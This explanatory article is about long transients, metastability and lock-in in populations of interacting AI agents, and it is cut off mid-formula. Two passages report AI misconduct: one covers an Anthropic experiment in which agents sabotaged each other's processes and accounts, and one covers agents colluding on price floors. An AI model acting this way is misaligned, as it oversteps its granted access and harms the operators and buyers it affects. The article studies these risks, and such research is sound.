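# Long transients before stable regimes in interacting AI agents

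## What transients, regimes and lock-in are

A group of AI agents that interact repeatedly forms a dynamical system, because what each agent does depends on what the others did before. Such a group may behave erratically for a while and then settle, or look settled for a long time and then change. A *transient* is behaviour that will end without any outside change, however long it lasts. A *regime* is a pattern of collective behaviour that persists over the period observed, whether or not it is permanent. The two can look alike, which matters most when the pattern is bad and still easy to change.

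In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic described an experiment in which the same set-up led to two very different endings. According to the news site Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), the researchers gave several agents access to the same computer system and told them to migrate the same Python backend into different programming languages. At first, the agents did not know about one another. Within four hours of noticing one another, they were fighting. They killed competing processes, locked one another out of accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and destroyed rival software. In other cases they stopped fighting, apologised in commit messages, removed their malicious code, agreed a truce and asked for a human to intervene.

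The researchers deliberately assigned the conflicting tasks and granted root privileges. The experiment therefore gives evidence about how a conflict escalates and ends, but it cannot show how often conflicts start, a limit that the commentary *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026) points out. Still, someone who observed only the sabotage would have seen a steady, repeating pattern and could not have told from it whether a truce was coming.

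### Two names and 24 agents

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a large language model (LLM) play a naming game. At each step, two randomly paired agents each pick a name. If the names match, both agents score 100 points; if not, both lose 50. Each agent sees a record of its own last five interactions, and its instructions don't mention a wider population. In the simplest version there are two names, Q and M. Neither is better in itself, but each is worth using once enough other agents use it.

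The payoffs determine how many agents must use M before it becomes the better choice. If a fraction *p* of the other agents use M, then playing M earns 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50 points on average, and playing Q earns 100 − 150*p*. M pays better when *p* is above one half. Suppose for now that the agents are much simpler than language models. At each step, one agent, chosen at random, looks at what the other 23 are using and takes whichever name pays better.

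The *state* of a system is the information needed to work out what can happen next and how likely it is. Here the state is *k*, the number of agents using M. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states in a run. If *k* is 13 or more, every agent that reconsiders switches to M or keeps it, so *k* rises to 24 and stays there. If *k* is 11 or less, it falls to 0. If *k* is exactly 12, the outcome depends on which agent reconsiders first. The states 0 and 24 are *attractors*, meaning sets of states that nearby trajectories approach and then never leave unless something disturbs them. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system ends up there. The basin of all-M (*k* = 24) is 13 to 24, and the basin of all-Q (*k* = 0) is 0 to 11. An attractor can also be a cycle, or a chaotic set within which the system never repeats a state.

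An *equilibrium* (a Nash equilibrium, unless stated otherwise) is a combination of strategies from which no single agent gains by deviating. All-Q and all-M both qualify, because a lone deviator would lose 50 points instead of gaining 100. Another equilibrium has every agent tossing a fair coin each time. Against coin-tossers, both names earn 25 points on average, so no agent gains by deviating. But this equilibrium is not an attractor, because once chance leads a few more agents to choose M, M earns more and the population moves further from the even split.

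Real agents also make errors and try things out. A standard model of this is the logit dynamics, in which an agent chooses M with probability

e^(β·u(M)) / (e^(β·u(M)) + e^(β·u(Q))),

where u is the payoff that each name would bring and β measures how strongly payoffs govern the choice. At β = 0 the agent picks at random; at very large β it almost always takes the better name. Under these dynamics all-Q no longer lasts for ever, since sooner or later enough agents will err together to carry *k* past 12. All-Q is then a *metastable state*: the system leaves it eventually, but only after a time much longer than its ordinary fluctuations.

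Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011) defined this idea precisely in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*. They call a probability distribution over states (ε, T)-metastable if a system that starts from it stays within distance ε of it for at least T steps. They wanted such a definition because the logit dynamics have only one long-run distribution, which in principle settles which equilibrium to expect, but the time a system needs to approach that distribution can grow exponentially with the number of players. In the naming game with errors, when β is large, the long-run distribution puts about half its weight near all-Q and half near all-M. This is correct as an average over an immense span of time, but it poorly describes any run short enough to observe.

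### When a steady pattern is a transient

In *Transient phenomena in ecology*, Hastings, Abbott and colleagues call a dynamical regime a long transient if it persists for a long time without being truly stable, and if the switch out of it takes far less time than the regime lasted. For example, a laboratory population of flour beetles kept an almost constant density for about 15 generations, or some 70 weeks, and then began to oscillate widely. Such a switch can happen without any immediate cause in the environment.

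In *Long transients in ecology*, Morozov, Abbott and colleagues (2020) define transients as occurring while every parameter of the system stays constant, and they also include patterns that drift very slowly instead of breaking suddenly. They call a transient "long" only if some parameter can increase the pattern's average lifetime without limit, as β can in the naming game with errors. They warn that an observer who watches the pattern for much less than that lifetime "can easily mistake it for an asymptotic state", meaning the system's final behaviour.

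All-Q with occasional errors is therefore both a regime, because it is the pattern an observer sees over some period, and a transient, because it would end if the observer waited long enough.

*Lock-in* is the point after which leaving a regime would take more time or resources than those affected have, so it depends on their circumstances as well as on the dynamics. If one company runs all 24 agents and can wipe their memories in a minute, all-Q is not locked in, however large its basin. If 24 companies run one agent each, the first to switch gives up 150 points in every interaction, and switching brings no gain until a dozen others have switched. In ecology, too, restoring the original ecosystem after a regime shift is typically difficult and costly, and sometimes impossible, according to *Regime shifts and climate responses of alpine grasslands in Gannan Prefecture, China*.

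### What changes: weights, memory or the mix of agents

Three things can change while a population of agents interacts. An agent's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Its *memory* or *context* is the record it reads before it acts. The *mix* is which agents the population contains and in what proportions.

| | Weights | Memory or context | Mix of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular learner | Change after every reward | Little or none | Usually constant within an experiment |
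| Deployed language-model agent | Usually constant during use | Changes with every interaction | Changes as operators add or remove agents |
| Successive model versions | Change at each release | May carry over or start empty | Changes as users move to the new version |

A tabular learner keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation, and learns by updating an entry whenever it receives a reward. The table plays the same role as the weights in a neural network.

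A language-model agent can adapt a good deal without any change to its weights. In the experiments of Ashery and colleagues, a Llama-3.1-70B agent with an empty memory chose the name M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After one successful interaction it repeated the successful name 99.4% of the time, and after one failure it switched 97.3% of the time. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) relies on fixed weights to simulate populations for up to 100,000 rounds without running a live model. It uses tables of each model's choice probabilities for every memory state the agent can reach.

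Change across versions is slower and comes in larger steps. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, compares it to natural selection, since developers and users replace agents according to how well they perform in use. A new version has different choice probabilities, so it can move the boundaries between basins even when every agent's memory is unchanged.

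Whether a pattern counts as a transient depends on what is included in the system. Suppose a convention among agents collapses when an operator swaps one model for another. If the system is only the agents, the cause is an outside change, and the convention may have been stable for the old model. If the system also includes developers and users, the same collapse is the end of a transient. Both descriptions are legitimate, but readers can't interpret a claim about how long a pattern will last unless they know which system it refers to.

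### Four claims about a settled population

"The population has stabilised" can mean that its behaviour looks steady, that it is at an equilibrium, that it is at an attractor, or that nobody can in practice change it any more. The naming-game experiments show why people should not treat these claims as interchangeable, as they often do.

Behaviour can be steady without being an equilibrium. Ashery and colleagues introduced committed agents that always used the rival name. When there were too few to convert the rest, the population settled into a lasting mixture of names. This was not an equilibrium, because under the game's payoffs each committed agent would have scored more by switching to the majority's name.

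An equilibrium need not be an attractor, even when every agent agrees. The same experimenters started populations in full consensus on the "weaker" of two names, the one less likely to win from a fresh start. That consensus is an equilibrium by the arithmetic above, but Llama-3.1-70B populations switched to the stronger name without any committed agents. The agents were not calculating payoffs, and their responses to a given memory were not symmetric between the two names, so the payoff table predicted the population's behavior poorly.

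An attractor can also be easy to change. In one run in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six committed agents took 162 interactions to completely overturn a convention that all 24 agents held. This was a single run of one model, chosen because that model converges, so it shows only that such a reversal can happen. Ashery and colleagues found that, even among populations in complete agreement, the committed group needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which name was established.

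The reverse inference also fails, because a pattern that is bound to end can still be locked in if it will outlast the people who have to live with it.

A population may not reach an attractor even if one exists. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses simulations by Flint and colleagues in which, above a certain population size, every run that reached consensus settled on the same word. In some cases the other word was also a stable equilibrium, but large populations never reached it from the same starting conditions. The critical size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. A trial with a few dozen agents might therefore show two possible outcomes when only one is possible in a full deployment.

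### Where the harm lies, and who raised the concern

Harm can come from the transient, from the final regime or from both. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and prices recovered most of the fall the same afternoon, so any damage came from the transient. Hammond and colleagues note that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed, although later studies concluded that they did not cause the crash. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, the transient was brief, and the harm would come from the regime that followed, in which buyers would pay higher prices. Machine reports that agents that could message one another privately had agreed on explicit price floors by the third round, and that without a private channel they still matched prices "to the penny" through public listings. A sabotage loop that never reached a truce would do harm in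 both phases.

Hammond and colleagues describe the general concern for AI agents as "destabilising dynamics". They argue that the usual game-theoretic approach of finding equilibria and asking whether they are desirable is too static for agents that adapt to one another, and they propose treating the whole population as a non-linear dynamical system. If the agents are non-adaptive, only their actions and the state of the environment vary, whereas adaptive agents also change their strategies according to a learning rule. A language-model agent with constant weights and a growing memory fits neither description neatly, because its behaviour changes while its parameters stay fixed.

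*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published in February 2025, lists feedback loops, cycles, chaos, abrupt phase transitions and shifts in the conditions that agents face among its dangers. It doesn't list long transients separately, but mentions in passing that any of the familiar patterns may be transient. It reports no known observations of chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems at that time, and most of the work it draws on concerns small abstract games with simple learners. Problems among groups of agents have since become less hypothetical. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* counts three prominent incidents within a year in which several agents acted together, and concludes that safety properties of single agents often fail to carry over to groups.

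Research supports three different expectations about how such populations behave over time. The first is that they settle quickly. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) found that debates between copies of the same model settled within 20 turns into a region of behaviour characteristic of that model. The second expectation, which comes mostly from ecology, is that apparent stability is often a long transient and may break down without any change in conditions. The third is that some populations never settle, because agents that learn from one another can cycle or behave chaotically for as long as they keep learning.

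## The case that AI agent populations settle quickly

The argument for fast settling is that copies of one language model share strong tendencies, so they respond alike to similar text. The agents also adjust to one another's messages, so their differences shrink as they interact. If each round removes even a tenth of the remaining disagreement, only about an eighth is left after 20 rounds. On this view, a developer who watches a population for an afternoon has probably seen the regime it will stay in.

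### Conversations that drift into a pattern

Ko and Geiping ran debates among seven models on 20 topics, with one agent arguing for and the other against. They turned every reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meaning close together, and subtracted the average for the topic so that what remained reflected the model's manner more than the topic. When both debaters were copies of one model, all the debates started in the same region and then moved apart, with each model moving towards its own region. The result was the same when both agents had a neutral role, and when they repeated some debates with other random seeds.

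The main measure overstates how distinct the areas are. Ko and Geiping score each model by dividing the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own final replies. This score can't fall below 1, because the distance already includes the model's own spread, and two models with identically distributed final replies would score 2. Ko and Geiping treat scores above 1 as separation, and the models score from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. A clustering test gives better evidence, and it shows that final replies group by model only weakly, though more than random relabelling would explain, and don't group by topic.

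The debates did not always narrow either. The spread of replies across topics fell between the first and last turns for three of the seven models and rose for the other four. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the same models' replies in self-play. Individual pairs ranged from 68.0% closer to 1.3% further apart.

Simpler set-ups produce a much more complete collapse. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected two base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each model saw only the other's latest message, at most 50 tokens (word fragments) long. The experimenters ran 50 conversations for 25 turns each, starting from different opening sentences. They judged that 35 fell into loops, such as an endless list of local shops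 that the speaker likes to visit. Some loops began early and others only in the last few turns, so 25 turns is too short to tell whether the other 15 conversations would have looped later.

Loops also appear when language models repeatedly paraphrase a text. According to *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, the wording ends up alternating between two versions, even when different models take turns. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes training checkpoints of Olmo, an open model, that locked into two-step exchanges of empty pleasantries between turns 2 and 11.

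### Why disagreement can halve every few rounds

DeGroot's classical model of opinion explains why agents might agree so quickly. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions.

Suppose agents A, B and C start at 1, 0.5 and 0 on a scale where 0 is against and 1 is for. Each puts 80% of the weight on its own opinion and 10% on each of the others:

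| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's new opinion | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B's new opinion | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C's new opinion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

After one round, A is at 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.85, B is still at 0.5, and C is at 0.15. The gap between A and C has shrunk from 1 to 0.7. The next round multiplies the gap by 0.7 again, bringing it to 0.49.

That 0.7 is the second-largest *eigenvalue* of the table. Some patterns of opinion keep their shape through a round of averaging and only change in size, and the eigenvalue is the number that multiplies them. Full agreement doesn't change at all, so its eigenvalue is 1, the largest possible. Every other such pattern involves disagreement, and the one with the second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, fades most slowly. The time for disagreement to halve is

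t½ = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|),

which gives 1.9 rounds when λ₂ is 0.7.

The same equation predicts much slower settling when the group is nearly split than when it is well connected. If A and C stop listening to each other and give that 10% to B instead, λ₂ rises to 0.8 and the halving time to 3.1 rounds. In a nearly split group, C exchanges only 1% of weight with each of the others, while A and B keep 80% on themselves and put 19% on each other. Then λ₂ is 0.97, and disagreement takes about 23 rounds to halve.

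Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested these predictions on networks of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that discussed a topic for 80 rounds. A separate model scored each message on how far it was for or against the topic. In 50 discussions of bitcoin, the standard deviation of opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, and an exponential curve fitted the decline closely (R² = 0.965). Across 110 experiments with different networks and weights, the measured halving times closely matched the formula.

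Some of this neatness comes from the instructions, which told each agent what percentage weight to give its own view. When the experimenters removed those percentages, the final disagreement doubled, from 0.083 to 0.165. DeGroot's model also failed to predict where the groups would end up. It treats the final opinion as a weighted average of the starting opinions, but that average fell in the right category (for, neutral or against) only 32% of the time, about as often as guessing. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, and discussions of veganism leaned the other way.

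A second eigenvalue appears in conversations between pairs. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, gave two copies of a model opposing personas and had them discuss a two-way choice for ten rounds. They pooled the conversations that started in disagreement and estimated two numbers: *b*, the chance that a disagreeing pair agrees on the next turn, and *a*, the chance that an agreeing pair falls out again. The share of pairs in agreement at turn *t* should then be

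p(t) = (b / (a + b)) · (1 − λᵗ), with λ = 1 − a − b.

This curve missed the observed share by 7.06 percentage points on average, against 12.22 for a constant.

The average can settle while individual pairs keep changing, though. If *a* were 0.1 and *b* 0.3, the share of agreeing pairs would come within half a point of its final 75% after ten rounds, yet each agreeing pair would still start to disagree after ten turns on average. Simhi and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect agreement from the models' internal activations. After a change of stance, agreement appeared in the models' statements before it fully appeared in the internal measure. Counting stated opinions may therefore make a population look settled somewhat too early.

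### How a convention forms, and how a minority overturns it

The best evidence for fast settling in groups larger than two comes from the naming game, which, unlike most conversations, gives agents a reason to agree. In their main experiment, Ashery and colleagues had 24 agents choose among ten names instead of two, and ran the game with four models.

Since all memories start empty, two agents rarely match at first. Agents usually keep a name that worked, so after a match both carry the same name into their next meetings. For a while several names are about equally popular. Then one gets ahead, the agents that use it match more often, and it takes over.

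Populations of three of the four models reached consensus by population round 15. Only Llama-2-70b-Chat, the least advanced model, took longer. A follow-up study by the same group defines a population round as one pairwise interaction per agent, which would make 15 rounds 360 interactions, or about 30 for each agent. Populations of 200 needed a similar number of rounds, and populations choosing among 26 names still reached consensus.

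Some names win more often than others, even when agents with empty memories show no preference. Ashery and colleagues traced this to small asymmetries in how a model responds to its own history. A Llama-3.1-70B agent that has failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, returns to M 84.8% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history returns to Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third interaction, this difference tilts choices towards M. Agents then meet M more often, which increases the tilt further.

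In the tests with committed agents, every other agent's memory started full of the established name. The experimenters counted the convention as overturned once 95% of interactions over the last three population rounds succeeded. Displacing the stronger name took a larger committed group. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* found a similarly wide range of thresholds among newer models. Committed agents overturned the convention in two models when they made up 20% of the population and in five when they made up 30% or more, but failed in two others at every fraction tested.

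These thresholds depend on how long the experimenters wait. Ashery and colleagues allowed 30 population rounds for three of their four models. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated much simpler agents that copy the majority of what they have seen around them, while a minority of committed agents wanders through the network. In many configurations the minority always won if the run lasted long enough, so they switched to measuring how long that took. Their result relies on local neighbourhoods and moving agents, which the naming game with random pairing doesn't have, but a minority that fails within 30 rounds there might still succeed in a longer run.

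### Group size changes the outcome more than the time

If larger groups took far longer to settle, a test with 24 agents would be a poor guide to a deployment of thousands. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using four models and eleven pairs of words. They simulated large populations from tables of choice probabilities, which is feasible because an agent that chooses between two words and remembers five interactions can be in only 1,365 memory states.

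Outcomes gradually became more consistent as groups grew. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. Populations do not always settle on the word that single agents prefer. Llama agents individually favour "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". Outcomes also differed between models. When the choice was between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his", despite almost identical individual tendencies.

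The time taken changed much less. In very small groups, early chance determines the outcome within a few population rounds. In groups of intermediate size, most runs are still quick, but some stay mixed for a long time. The most common consensus time grows with the logarithm of the population, and if it is proportional to that logarithm, going from 100 agents to 10,000 only doubles it. Above the critical size, the most common time levels off, and in very large groups nearly all runs take about the same time. All these times are in population rounds, and a round involves more interactions in a larger group. Measured in hours, a large population is therefore equally fast only if its agents interact in parallel.

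Flint and colleagues explain the predictability with an equation for an infinitely large population. If x_k is the fraction of agents in memory state k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. Chance has dropped out, so the starting point determines the result. Consensus on either word is a fixed point, at which nothing changes. Whether the population returns there after a small disturbance depends on the sign of another eigenvalue, which for most combinations of model and words is favourable for at least one of the two.

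Some Llama populations are exceptions. With the words "less" and "more", both consensus states are unstable, so a large population that comes close to agreeing moves away again. Large Llama populations also often failed to agree on "old" or "young". In a different kind of experiment, *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) found no population that noise kept dispersed.

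Richer tasks can take much longer. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), populations had to agree on names for several objects at once. Every configuration eventually reached 95% agreement, but two agents with three objects took 16 rounds on average, while 20 agents with ten objects took 4,572. The classical naming game, in which agents keep lists of candidate names, also takes longer as the population grows. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) gives its consensus time as proportional to N^(3/2) single interactions for N agents, so going from 100 agents to 10,000 means ten times as many interactions per agent. "Tens of rounds" is therefore a fair summary for a choice between a few options but not for a shared vocabulary, and real agents probably have to coordinate on many things at once.

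### Agreement without interaction

Agents may also agree quickly because they are the same model, without influencing one another. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, for example, six models reached a naming convention by interaction 50, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. For the five whose records survive, the agents matched in all of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. Ashery and colleagues had guarded against this by shuffling the list for each agent at every interaction.

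Shuffling can't rule out that a model has learned from its training data how naming games end, which is the objection Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. The naming-game experimenters respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the strength and direction of the collective bias differ between models, which would be odd if models were reproducing a known result. This is a good answer about which name wins but a weaker one about how quickly agents settle, since every model could have learned that such games end in consensus and still favour a different name.

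*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) offers a way to measure the two influences separately. The *coupling gain*, γ, is how far an agent moves its stated opinion when a neighbour's opinion moves by one point. An agent with a gain of 0 ignores its neighbour, and one with a gain of 1 copies it. Across five recent models, γ ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An impersonal number moved the agents about as much as a neighbour's opinion did, so γ measures responsiveness to evidence in general rather than social influence specifically.

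Yang then starts groups from randomised opinions and compares the final average with the initial one. If agents only average, a group that starts at 30 out of 100 ends near 30, one that starts at 70 ends near 70, and a plot of final against initial averages has a slope of 1. If the model's prior belief decides everything, both groups end in the same place and the slope is 0. In general,

m* = (1 − κ)·m₀ + κ·p, with κ = η / (1 − γ),

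where m₀ and m* are the initial and final averages, p is the prior belief and η is its pull in each round. Coupling therefore amplifies a prior. With η at 0.1, the prior accounts for 11% of the final opinion when γ is 0.1, but for half of it when γ is 0.8.

On debatable questions such as remote work and nuclear power, groups of all four models Yang tested this way settled on the average of their starting opinions. On whether the Earth is flat, groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 agents ended about 46 points below their starting average, while Gemini groups stayed at theirs. Those drops might only have reflected opinions piling up at the end of the scale, so Yang also asked what percentage of the Earth is covered by water. Qwen groups ended near the correct answer of 71% whether they started below or above it, but DeepSeek and Gemini groups again kept their starting average.

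This seems to conflict with the bitcoin discussions of Yazici and colleagues, in which the starting opinions hardly mattered even though the question is debatable. The studies used different models and forms of message, but run length may explain part of the conflict. Yang's runs lasted only a few rounds, while those of Yazici and colleagues lasted 80. Suppose that a group's average moves 5% of the way towards the model's prior in each round. After four rounds, 81% of the original gap remains, and after 80 rounds less than 2% does. A short test would then suggest that agents average their starting opinions, even if a longer one would show them converging on the prior. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, agents can agree with one another early and then drift together for much longer, so an observer who tracks only their disagreement will conclude too soon that the population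 has settled.

Strong mutual influence, the other half of the argument, is not universal either. Yang had groups of six agents argue in free text for four rounds. The Claude and GPT-5.5 groups nearly agreed, with final spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points, but the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed between 59 and 76 points apart. DeepSeek had the highest coupling gain in one-to-one tests, so those tests were a misleading guide to convergence. Across 16 models, a stronger response to a whole group writing in free text predicted a smaller final spread (r = −0.70). Four rounds are too few to know whether the divided groups would have stayed divided.

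When agents share priors, questioning a single agent may be enough to predict the regime. This helps less if the population is built from several models or if its model is about to change. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) suggests that agents influence one another only through the text currently in the prompt, and that nothing accumulates inside them from round to round. If so, an operator who cleared the messages would remove whatever part of the agents' agreement came from interaction, but not the part that came from the prior.

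### Runs that stop once agents agree

Ashery and colleagues write that a population adheres to its convention "indefinitely". Their measurements make persistence plausible, since a Llama-3.1-70B agent that has succeeded twice with M plays M again 99.9% of the time. But after two successes with Q, it repeats Q only 98.9% of the time, which allows for the occasional errors that make a convention metastable. *The emergence of consensus*, a primer by Baronchelli, one of the experimenters, notes that most models treat consensus as permanent once reached, while consensus among people is often fragile.

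Longer simulations reveal less about whether agreement lasts than their length suggests. Flint and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 population rounds but ended a run as soon as it reached consensus, so their long runs are the ones that failed to agree. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) gave 16 agents on fixed networks up to 1,600 interactions, a limit based on convergence times in the classical naming game. That leaves some time to observe a settled group, but the theory behind the limit only predicts when agreement arrives, not how long it lasts.

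A short test of whether consensus lasts can rule out only rapid breakdown. Suppose that 40 populations reach consensus and all keep it for another 30 rounds, for a total of 1,200 rounds without a breakdown. If the chance of a breakdown is the same in every round, the test excludes, with 95% confidence, only chances above about 3 in 1,200 per round, or average lifetimes shorter than about 400 rounds. Agents that complete a round every minute would complete 400 rounds in less than seven hours.

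## The case that apparent stability can be a long transient

A population that has kept one pattern for 400 rounds may keep it forever, or it may be a tenth of the way through a transient. Ecologists know this problem well because their records of a fish stock or a forest often cover few generations. In *Transient phenomena in ecology* (2018), Hastings and colleagues argued that an ecosystem can look settled for dozens or even hundreds of generations and then shift abruptly with no change in its surroundings.

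The older explanation of such a shift is a *tipping point*, at which a slow outside change, such as warming, removes the stable state the system was in. Morozov and colleagues warn that the two explanations call for different responses. Someone who assumes a tipping point will look for a recent cause, and perhaps for the statistical warning signals that tipping points can produce. In a long transient, there may be no cause, or the cause may lie far in the past.

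Shallow lakes in the Netherlands are a well-documented case. Researchers followed about 70 of them after a fall in the water level had helped plants to spread and made the water clear. When the level rose again, clear water was no longer a stable state. Some lakes turned murky straight away, but others stayed clear for more than four years. That is only a few generations of the plants, whereas Morozov and colleagues require a long transient to last much longer than a generation. The rising water was also an outside change that started the process, but the lakes that stayed clear for years needed no further change to turn murky.

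### Lingering where nothing is stable

Hastings and colleagues attribute the lakes' delay to a *ghost attractor*, a region where an attractor existed before conditions changed. If a ball rests in a hollow and the hollow flattens into a very gentle slope, the ball will roll away, but at first so slowly that it seems to be at rest.

The simplest equation with a ghost is

dx/dt = e + x².

When e is negative, x has a stable resting point at −√|e| and an unstable one at +√|e|. As e rises to zero the two points meet and vanish, and when e is positive x can only increase. It moves slowest at x = 0, where its speed is e. *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems* (Koch, Nandan and colleagues, 2024) solves the equation with an arctangent. The solution implies that x takes π/√e to go from far below zero to far above it, which is 31 time units when e is 0.01 and 3,142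 when e is 0.000001. In the slower case, x measured to two decimal places would read 0.00 for about 2,750 of those units.

Among AI agents, a ghost could appear when a new model version or a slightly larger group of committed dissenters has just made a convention unsustainable. If the law above applies to the naming game, cutting a committed group's excess over the critical size to a quarter would about double the time it needs to win.

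A *crawl-by* happens near a *saddle*, a resting point that attracts the system from some directions and repels it in others. The system drifts in along an attracting direction, stays nearby for a while and leaves along a repelling one. If its distance from the saddle grows at rate r, the stay lasts

(1/r) · ln(exit distance / starting distance).

If a system's distance from a saddle grows exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per round, it takes 69 rounds to go from 0.0001 to 0.1. Starting ten times closer adds only 23 rounds, while halving the rate doubles the time. The flour beetle populations that kept a constant density for 15 generations probably stayed near a saddle in this way. The model that fits their dynamics has a saddle, and only some of the cultures went through the steady phase, even though their starting numbers were similar.

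The same formula may explain why consensus times in the simulations of Flint and colleagues grew with the logarithm of group size. Populations tend to move away from an even split between two words. In a group of N agents, early chance produces an imbalance of roughly 1/√N, so a larger group starts closer to the even split and needs extra time, proportional to ln N, to leave it. Above the critical size, the model's own bias pushes every group away from the even split about equally at the start, so the time should level off, as Flint and colleagues found. Confirming this explanation would require measuring how fast small imbalances grow. If it is right, populations of language models go through short crawl-bys.

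Flint and colleagues also report "metastable dynamics" in the Llama populations for which consensus on either "less" or "more" is unstable. Suppose one agent in 1,000 dissents, the dissenting share grows exponentially at a rate of 0.05 per round, and observers notice it at 10%. The group then looks unanimous for about 92 rounds. The growth rate here is invented, but the instability comes from the model's measured choice probabilities.

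When several saddles form a loop, the system can visit them repeatedly. Morozov and colleagues describe a model of three species that beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. Each species dominates in turn, and the visits grow longer by a constant factor with each lap. If the factor is 1.5, visits on the tenth lap last 38 times as long as those on the first. Without noise, the system would go on switching forever, but an observer could mistake the lengthening visits for a sign that it was settling down.

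Ghosts can also form chains. Koch and colleagues describe a *ghost channel*, in which the flow out of one ghost leads into the next, and a *ghost cycle*, in which the last ghost leads back to the first. A system can therefore pass through several apparently settled regimes in a fixed order without any of them being stable. *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (Koch and Nandan, 2026) extends the idea to ghosts that a system can leave in more than one direction. In its simulated network of 12 genes, some runs ended up cycling endlessly among three ghosts, while others passed through two ghosts and then reached a steady state. However, Koch and Nandan set every gene close to its threshold, which they admit is perhaps too strong an assumption for real gene networks.

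### Slow variables behind a steady surface

In some systems, one part changes quickly and another slowly. The fast part soon reaches a balance, which lasts until the slow part has changed enough to destroy it. If the slow part changes at a fraction ε of the fast part's speed, the balance lasts about 1/ε time units, measured on the fast part's timescale, or roughly 100 units when ε is 0.01. For example, spruce budworms breed much faster than the fir trees they eat. They stay rare for long periods, then multiply suddenly once the condition of the foliage has slowly changed enough.

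This mechanism has the clearest counterpart in AI. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats a model's weights as the slow variable and text generation as the fast one. Agents might therefore keep a convention through thousands of conversations and lose it soon after a weight update.

Membership can also be a slow variable. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) examined 42 online communities of AI agents and found that the agents' language tended to converge in 23 of them. It then looked separately at long-standing members, those active in at least 10 of 18 weeks. Only 31 communities had enough of these members to analyse, and none of the communities that converged overall showed significant convergence among them. The convergence came from changes in who was taking part, so a study that followed the same agents throughout would have missed it. This is good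 evidence that a slow variable can change a population's behaviour, but it doesn't show the sudden shift that would end a long transient.

Slow change is also easy to miss if observers track the wrong quantity. Pasion and Magpantay (2026), in *Nonequilibrium transient centers in continuous-time systems*, study cases in which one measured quantity stays almost constant while the rest of the system keeps moving. A *transient centre* is a state near which such a quiet phase can last arbitrarily long and still end. Their example is the "honeymoon period" of an epidemic, when infections stay near zero while the susceptible population slowly changes, until an outbreak becomes possible. They prove that, under certain conditions, the quiet phase ends no later than

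(1/m) · ln(S / G₀),

where G₀ is the initial speed of the measured quantity, S is the speed that counts as fast, and m is the lowest rate at which the speed grows. This is the crawl-by formula with speeds in place of distances.

Disagreement could play the part of infections in a group of language-model agents that agree early and then drift together towards their model's prior.

### Chaos that does not age

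A system can also behave irregularly for a long time and then become regular. This happens near a *chaotic saddle*, a set of states within which the motion is chaotic but from which there is a narrow way out. Until a run finds the way out, it looks just like permanent chaos. Chaotic motion quickly scrambles the system's position, so the chance of escape is about the same in every period. The probability that the transient is still going after time t is then

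e^(−t/τ),

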